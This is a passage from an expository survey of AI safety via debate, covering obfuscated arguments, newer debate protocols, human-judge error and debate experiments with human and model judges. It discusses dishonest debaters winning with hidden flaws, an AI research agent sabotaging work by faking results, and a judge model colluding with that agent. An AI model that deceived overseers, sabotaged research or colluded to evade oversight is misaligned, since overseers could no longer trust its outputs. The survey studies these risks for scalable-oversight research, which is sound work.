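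### Flaws that neither debater can find

Splitting the argument has its own weakness, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Bob may know that Alice's argument contains a false step but be unable to find it. For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. Bob knows from the test that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number.

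That argument might look suspicious to a judge, but Barnes and Christiano also give a more general method. To defend a false claim *F*, Alice picks a statement *A* that neither debater can evaluate and that is about as likely to be true as false. She argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. She then splits each claim in a similar way, choosing the new statements so that a true claim splits into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false.

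In each of the ten rounds, Bob can only guess which of the two parts contains the false claim. He reaches it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so Alice wins more than 99.9% of the time. A judge who instead checked claims at random would need 922 checks for a 90% chance of finding the false one. Rejecting every argument this long wouldn't help, because an honest debater may also need 1,024 claims, all of them true. A judge who checks only a handful of claims will almost always find them all true, whether or not the argument contains a false one.

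Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when people debated physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they studied. The honest arguments were also long, and some had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been spelled out. The honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident about a single claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power.

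### Putting odds on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right, and splits it in turn. In the last round the human oracle answers, and Alice receives

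reward = *s* × (answer − Bob's probability)

where the answer is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *s* is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. Rewards in earlier rounds work similarly and punish Bob if his probabilities don't fit together, as when he calls the conclusion false but all of its parts true.

The earlier argument with 1,024 claims and one hidden flaw can also be split into four parts at each of five levels. Bob knows that one of the first four parts is false but not which, so he gives each a 1/4 chance of being false. When Alice picks one, he gives each of its four parts a 1/16 chance, and so on down to 1/1,024 for a single claim. If Alice says that Bob's probability that this claim is true is too low, she is almost certainly right, but she gains only 1/1,024. In the rare case that the claim is false,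 she loses 1,023/1,024. On average she gains nothing from an argument that would have won almost every debate under the old rules.

For any strategy that Alice uses, the proof constructs a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. He needs more computing power than she does, and the bound on how much more contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about 4,000 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for splits with few parts, if at all.

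The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice, because a dishonest Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The stakes rise each round so that she can recover her earlier losses when the human answer replaces Bob's probabilities. This works only if small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The stability condition uses a number, ρ, to limit how much the doubt can grow. If each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

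Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. To overturn it, a sixth of all the studies would have to switch sides, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of its *q* parts to be true, ρ is *q*, the highest possible value. An honest Alice needs only one sufficiently stable way to split her claim, but if there is none, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. An honest Bob can still beat a false argument, whether or not it is stable. The original preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's present authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

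*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either pick a part at random for her to defend or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice needs a majority of 99 published papers to support a statistical assumption, and she claims that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Without knowing which ones are false, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one. If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so he can object that the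 argument is too sensitive. If an argument combines its claims in another way, Bob works out how often to pick each one by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

The chance of catching a lie falls with each level of splitting, but it is still at least 1/ρᵈ after *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that chance to at least 99% and requires at most 293 human answers. If each split has 99 parts, the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

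The guarantee now holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect the new arrangement to make training easier and more stable.

They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking the oracle questions, they need to ask on the order of ρᵈ questions between them. For 1,024 claims that must all be true, they would have to ask about at least 922 of them to be right 95% of the time. Long chains of reasoning therefore remain a problem, and the new protocols rule against whoever relies on one. A protocol might escape this limit if it could use knowledge of how people arrive at their answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone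 could inspect human judgement the way one can read a program's code.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to inspect. They call the smallest number that suffices the debate query complexity. For every problem in PSPACE, it grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (The exact class is slightly larger, because the judge may also use a fixed hint for each question length.)

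The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation that the judge would have carried out to decide the debate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are *m* operations, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn where Bob is pointing, then three more bits for that operation's result and its two inputs. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, because each bit read can at most double the number of places where the judge might look.

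For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge reads at around 20, which is the minimum. By their formula, the judge reads 23 bits if deciding the debate takes a million operations, and 43 if it takes a trillion. These numbers are still tiny, but they shouldn't be read as counts of human judgements, because most of the bits only specify where to look and the judge makes just one check.

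The number of queries is far below Li and colleagues' limit because the debaters here have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the false step is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with limited computing power could keep the number this low, and how many more queries would be needed for judgements about human values.

### Whether training finds the winning strategy

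A winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that two debaters might learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and that one would then start winning by going back to lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem mathematically. Its debaters don't know in advance what will persuade the judge, and they see only the verdicts, not the right answers.

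In one example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. Alice proposes an answer and supports it with one of two arguments. The judge gives the right answer after the first argument whatever Bob says, but agrees with Bob after the second. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob disagrees with her, she loses and tries something else, and the expected number of wrong answers over the whole run is at most 1.5. If he agrees, the judge accepts her answer, so she has no reason to change it and is wrong in every round from then on.

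If Bob, the opponent, wants to minimise his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to disagree with Alice, because in the worst case she has the unbeatable argument and he loses every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues address this by counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which are known as his regret.

Even this doesn't always work. In another example, opponents who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also make learning much worse. These are small, invented problems, so they are weak evidence of how often real debate training fails. But they show that the earlier theorems don't imply that training will succeed.

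### Where the right answers come from

All of these theorems about who wins a debate treat the human answers as correct. The right answer to the original question is the one someone would reach by working through the entire argument and consulting the human oracle wherever it called for a judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the formal analyses as treating human judgements "as defining what is correct". In the 2023 protocol, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it, the judge settles the disputed step with the oracle's help and declares the winner to be the debater whose position is correct, which here means the one the oracle supports.

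Suppose three-quarters of people would mistakenly call one of the caffeine studies clearly flawed. In the theory, 3/4 is still the correct probability. Alice wins by predicting it, and Bob loses if he disputes it, even though he is right about the study. Letting the oracle answer at random doesn't help, because its probabilities still count as correct.

Irving and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018, that Alice might open with a false statement that the judge already believes. If a debate about masks comes down to a claim that the judge wrongly rejects, the debater who also rejects it has the advantage under the protocols in these proofs. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, a problem that later protocols try to address. If the last question in a debate is whether a satire shows too little respect for a religion,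 two people who disagree would be two different oracles, and the theorems would apply equally to either.

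## Theory of judges who make mistakes

To study judges who make mistakes, researchers have to compare the human oracle's answers with a truth that doesn't depend on them.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, tried to do this in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He models the human oracle as a function

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of possible answers and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over those answers. If someone asks whether a homemade cloth mask blocks aerosols less well than a surgical mask, *H* might answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, because people differ and because one person may answer differently on another day.

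Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" and 70% of people answer "yes". The wrong answers are then random error, which repeated sampling reduces, and the majority of 25 independent answers is right 98% of the time. If only 30% of people answer "yes", the error is systematic. The majority of 25 is then wrong 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong result more likely.

Debate is a shortcut for working through the entire argument, a computation that Irving calls *M*. For debate to be safe, *M* has to be safe when it runs on the answers people really give. It must repeat questions often enough to correct for random errors, and where people are systematically wrong, it must use other questions that avoid the mistake. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

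### What a majority vote can fix

The arithmetic of majority votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a panel of independent judges who each have the same probability *p* of being right about a yes-or-no question. If *p* is above one half, a larger panel is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If *p* is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero. For five judges, the probability that at least three are right is

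10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* = 0.6 this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. With *p* = 0.4 it comes to 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 32%.

Independence means that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge's mistake any more likely. People who share a misconception aren't independent, and neither are language models that learned from the same text. If five judges always give the same verdict, the panel is only as accurate as any one of them. The small-model panels that Laddha and colleagues tested came close to this, because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes.

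Shared errors can even make a panel less accurate than its members. Every judge in the columns below is right on 60% of questions overall, and the columns differ only in how that accuracy varies from question to question.

| Judges on the panel | 60% right on every question | 80% right on two-thirds of questions, 20% on the rest | 90% right on two-fifths of questions, 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
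| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| 25 | 85% | 67% | 49% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% | 41% |

In the middle column, no panel, however large, can be right more than two-thirds of the time. In the last column, the majority of judges are wrong on most questions, and adding judges makes the panel more likely to choose the popular wrong answer. Individual judges would score 60% in all three cases, so a developer couldn't tell from testing them individually whether a panel would help.

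### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Since voting can't remove an error that most people share, Irving changes the debate instead. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a classifier *R*, which marks some questions with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human oracle, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. The only limit is on how many questions he marks:

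Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from μ

Suppose Alice says that the cloth mask is just as good, and her argument rests on a false claim about fabric that most people believe. An honest Bob marks that question and gives the right answer. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, he can correct all their mistakes, so Alice does no better than she would if people were always right.

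A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true statement. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so he can change ten answers. If Alice's argument needs four particular answers to be true, he changes one of them and wins. But if she claims that most of 40 drug trials were well run, and people would judge that 31 were, Bob can only reduce that number to 21, which is still a majority. If people would judge that 30 were well run, he could reduce the number to 20, and she would lose.

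If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors on a fraction ε of questions. A true statement with only fragile arguments loses, and its negation may also lose in a separate debate, so a loss doesn't show that a statement is false. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

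Bob's classifier is also far too large to write down, because it has to cover every question that could come up. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination. After the question arrives, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the system asks Cliff, then resets him so that his later answers can't depend on earlier ones. It also asks Cliff about a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. Alice and Bob can predict Cliff's answers and take them into account when they debate.

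Cliff would need to have thought through many questions in advance. Irving suggests building him up gradually as the debate narrows, but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the branches can't each have a separate allowance of marks.

### How often people are wrong, and about what

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that nobody could verify ε by experiment. For many important questions, there are no true answers to compare the human ones with.

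Irving replied that more effort sometimes produces more accurate answers, for instance from a team of experts with plenty of time, and that comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this wasn't amazing, but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

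Neither reply fully answers Dai. A careful team can expose mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but not the ones the team itself makes. And the point at which a system stops being useful doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If progress stops at 1% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, Bob can't correct all their mistakes, so the guarantee fails.

Dai also doubted that many statements would survive Bob's changes. His analogy replaces people with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program that Alice can't analyse by herself. If ε is a share of all programs, the answers relevant to this one are a tiny share of all the answers, so Bob can overwrite them all and leave Alice nothing to base her argument on. The analogy assumes that Bob chooses which answers to change after seeing the question, as he appears to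 do in the version with Cliff.

The same could happen with people. If 0.1% of the questions people normally answer are about masks and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite every answer about masks.

That problem comes from measuring ε on a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get. The alternative is to measure it on the questions that trained debaters put to the oracle. Irving warns that the two error rates could be very different. People might be wrong on only 1% of natural questions, but debaters could learn to end their arguments on exactly those. The oracle would then be wrong almost every time a debate consulted it.

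Developers can at least see which questions the debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural distribution of questions. But an error rate measured on the debaters' questions may stop applying once further training changes them. A protocol could report uncertainty whenever a debate moves too far from the questions people are used to answering, but it would then be least useful on new kinds of problems, where developers most want help.

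### Human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. They argue that debate training can make the agent's answers mostly correct, that continued training during use can keep them that way, and that sabotage would take more bad actions than the remaining errors allow. In a post about the paper, they list good human input among the argument's requirements, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn it a high reward.

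Human input matters because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with the full computation *M*, in which judges decide every branch of the argument. The judge in training is a model that imitates people, so they need to limit both the systematic errors people make about the world and those the model makes in imitating people. The model might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Since it doesn't have to be superhuman, they hope developers could rule this out by showing that it isn't capable of doing so.

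Buhl and colleagues offer fewer solutions for errors made by human judges. Trial debates in mathematics would show how often human judges are wrong, but the result might not hold in subjects without checkable answers. In those subjects, researchers could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. They hope to improve it with better tools, better-chosen judges, and rules that let debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong.

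In the final step of Buhl and colleagues' argument, shared errors matter more than the average error rate suggests. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are independent, a run contains about ten bad actions, and 50 is practically impossible. But if the judges share a false belief about one research topic, all the bad actions could fall in the one run in a hundred that deals with that topic. That run would then contain 1,000 bad actions, while the average stayed at 1%. Training during use wouldn't correct this, because it relies on the same judges. Buhl and colleagues warn that errors could add up if separate runs coordinate, but a false belief shared by the judges could have this effect within a single run.

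### Research that is hard to judge

Three of the same researchers have since become more pessimistic about a related plan, in which AI agents do much of the research on keeping later AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

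Their argument is about what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some of these tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. These probably include deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the intentions of a more capable one.

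Bowkis and colleagues expect that when debate splits a hard question into parts, some of the parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole but, according to the paper, nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

Training an agent on human approval also leaves it with the mistakes that reviewers miss, so a reviewer who reliably catches mistakes in colleagues' papers may be less reliable with the agent's.

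Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and are worthless if that theory is wrong. If the theory still has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the model is pursuing its own goals is about 5%. Debate protocols have no good way of handling this, because they typically combine the parts of an argument by deduction, and these parts are probabilities that depend on one another.

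Experts can all be wrong together for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and a panel of 101 of them would not have caught the mistake. They changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes, since a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

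### Studying the judges

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgements enter at every stage of training a model to behave well, from choosing the data to auditing the result. Yet they note that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgements. They call for a research programme on five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning and limited expertise.

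A jury could reduce some of these problems. Its members can divide up the reading, and their careless mistakes will tend to cancel out. But voting can't supply expertise that none of them has or remove a bias they all share. For example, people who judge a new safety method may well all want it to work.

Psychologists already know a good deal about some of these biases. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it. They say researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. Applying it could help Irving's protocol, which only has to allow for errors whose locations are unknown. Once experimenters know that a third option distorts people's choices, they can leave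 it out and use a smaller ε.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, is much less hopeful about what people can manage. At a conference in August 2026, he debated Irving and said he expected superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. If Yudkowsky is right, choosing better judges from those institutions may not be enough, because they could all share the mistakes that matter most.

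### Which answers are the errors

Vote counts alone can't show whether a panel is better or worse than chance. Two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions, and so do two who are each right 40% of the time. Panels of five such judges split three to two, four to one and five to zero equally often at either accuracy, although the majority is right 68% of the time with the better judges and 32% with the worse ones. To tell the two panels apart, someone has to know the right answer to at least some of the questions.

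Inconsistent answers give a lower bound on people's error rate, as they do for model judges, but Irving's protocol needs an upper bound. Researchers can measure the error rate on questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. A developer would still have to assume that people make errors at a similar rate on problems nobody has solved.

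The request for a satire of a religion may have no right answer, in which case there is no error rate to estimate. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of allowing the satire, a panel of 101 will allow it 98% of the time, but that figure measures only how reliably the panel reports the majority view. In Irving's protocol, Bob could overwrite answers that put free expression first or answers that put respect for religion first, and neither change would correct a mistake if there is no right answer.

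## Debate experiments with human judges

Experiments with human judges measure how often a debate leads people to the correct answer, which the researchers already know. The judges must not know the answer, and it must be hard for them to find without help.

### Hiding the text from the judge

Most of these experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. One question is about the main concern of an alien spaceship that has captured some people. Both answers say that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but the right answer says to its masters and the wrong one says to bounty hunters. A debater defending the wrong answer can argue that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The opponent can then quote the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine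 the passengers.

In the standard design, the debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap between people and a future AI system that knows much more than they do. Fiction works well because general knowledge is little help, and software can check every quote against the text. But a future AI system might also reason or persuade better than its judges, which hiding a text doesn't imitate. It might also have learned things from thousands of examples that no single quote could prove.

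The usual baseline is consultancy, with a consultant who has read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. The even split makes consultancy comparable with debate, where each answer is equally likely to be right, but it also means a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half of the time. A judge who trusted a real assistant that is usually right would usually be right too, so this baseline can't show whether debate is better than trusting a good model.

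### Two null results

In the first experiments with QuALITY, the judges could read the story but had only 90 seconds for each question. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The researchers recruited 194 judges online. The judges sometimes saw only the story, sometimes also the selected passages, and sometimes the arguments as well.

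The passages made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. The judges were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time with only the story, 72.3% to 74.0% with the passages, and 67.7% to 71.7% with passages and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

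The two sides in that experiment hadn't answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had five minutes per judgement. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counterarguments. These differences weren't statistically significant. Paying judges more to abstain when they were unsure didn't reveal a benefit either. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers who reread a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

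### People as debaters

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judges altogether. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and they served as both debaters and judges. A judge could question the debaters, had to say after each round how likely each answer was, and decided when to stop. The researchers ranked the judges by their average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

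A judge who stops at once and assigns 50% to each answer scores −1. After continuing twice, a judge who assigns 90% to the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who assigns it 10% scores about −3.4. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the benefit disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used, and it was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges were right more often with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant (87%) than with an honest one (74%). A judge who gave even odds at the start and then left would have scored −1. The average score was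 higher than that in the human debates and lower in the other three set-ups.

The comparison between human debate and consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. They also treated every session as independent in the significance test, although some sessions shared a story or a question. They checked their result with partial controls, but its *p*-value was 0.04, so even small effects from these problems could make it statistically insignificant.

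### Models as debaters

A larger experiment the following year found a gap of the same size with AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and software marked which quotes came from the story. In the final test, 21 trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen judges who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, without looking at their accuracy.

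| Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could take part (*p* = 0.048). The 60% is less directly comparable, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Human judges were also good at knowing when they might be wrong. In the debates they only read, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and those verdicts were right 94% of the time. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%, so the judges can't all have made the same mistakes.

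Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the experts become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters out of four language models, with different amounts of selection among drafts, and had them compete before a model judge. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

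A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 76% of debates. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge prefers, so calculating them doesn't require an answer key. When two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if that model had a high rating. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

Selecting for persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues think consultants improved more on wrong answers because the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right ones. Most of this evidence comes from model judges. In a smaller test, human judges were less accurate after debates between weaker models than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, though the questions were different.

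The finding matters for training because rewarding a model for winning would favour the truth in debate and work against it in consultancy. But picking the best of 16 drafts is much weaker pressure than training on thousands of verdicts. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters in their experiment may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and rereading their debates cannot reveal these.

### Where the benefit comes from

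Michael and colleagues suggest that they found a benefit where Parrish and colleagues hadn't because their judges could ask questions, could continue the debate, and had to rely entirely on the debaters because they couldn't read the story. Khan and colleagues' results make the last difference the most likely reason. Their human judges were equally accurate with and without the chance to ask questions, and extra rounds didn't help their model judges. Judges who can skim the story may learn little from the debaters' arguments that they couldn't find out on their own.

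Much of the rise from 60% to 88% therefore probably came from information that any honest extract from the story would have supplied. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. This fits the 2022 result that selected passages helped people and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need verifiable evidence in other fields too, because a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a story to support it.

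Consultants can quote too, so the comparison with consultancy shows more about what an opponent adds. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, and in 52% of those in the 2023 experiment, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When debates ended with the wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the honest side had overlooked or misused good evidence (67% and 46%), which more skilled debaters might avoid.

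An opponent's value also depends on how often the expert would mislead the judge without one. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants were honest nine times out of ten and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time, about the same as in the debates. A judge who accepted every consultant's answer would be right 90% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because judges would behave differently if they knew that the consultant was usually right.

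Debate seems able to beat consultancy even when no text is hidden from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) balanced the judges by prior belief and hid nothing from them. The judges' accuracy improved after debate but not after consultancy.

### Judges who trust the model

*Confirmation Bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examines how people behave with a model they expect to be right. It first revisits an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. There is a simpler way to get such a result than the successful oversight it appeared to show.

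Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. A model scores 70%, including on the questions the person can't answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the team scores 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%. The team beats both members, although the person has never caught a mistake by checking the model's reasoning. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the team does no better than the model.

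Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the transcripts for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. The pattern didn't appear on QuALITY, where people hadn't read the stories and so couldn't already know the answers.

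In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could consult GPT-3.5 while answering difficult two-option questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people using it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw one argument for each answer reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people more time and a better model. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the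 questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done slightly better than the average participant.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when these were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Some extra confidence is reasonable if a search for mistakes in a usually reliable model's answer finds none. But several participants treated the lack of a contradiction as confirmation, in fields where they might not have recognised one. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

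These results are weak evidence about debate itself, since nobody in the study saw debaters answer each other over several rounds. But they do show a weakness in the earlier QuALITY experiments, where judges had no reason to favour either answer. Someone who oversees a capable AI system will often know or guess which answer the system would give. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer. They knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

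### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by exploiting the judge's biases. In each debate, one language model accuses the culprit in a short detective story and another accuses an innocent suspect. Both models know the story, but the judge doesn't. Each model describes the scene, then makes its accusation, then gives a rebuttal.

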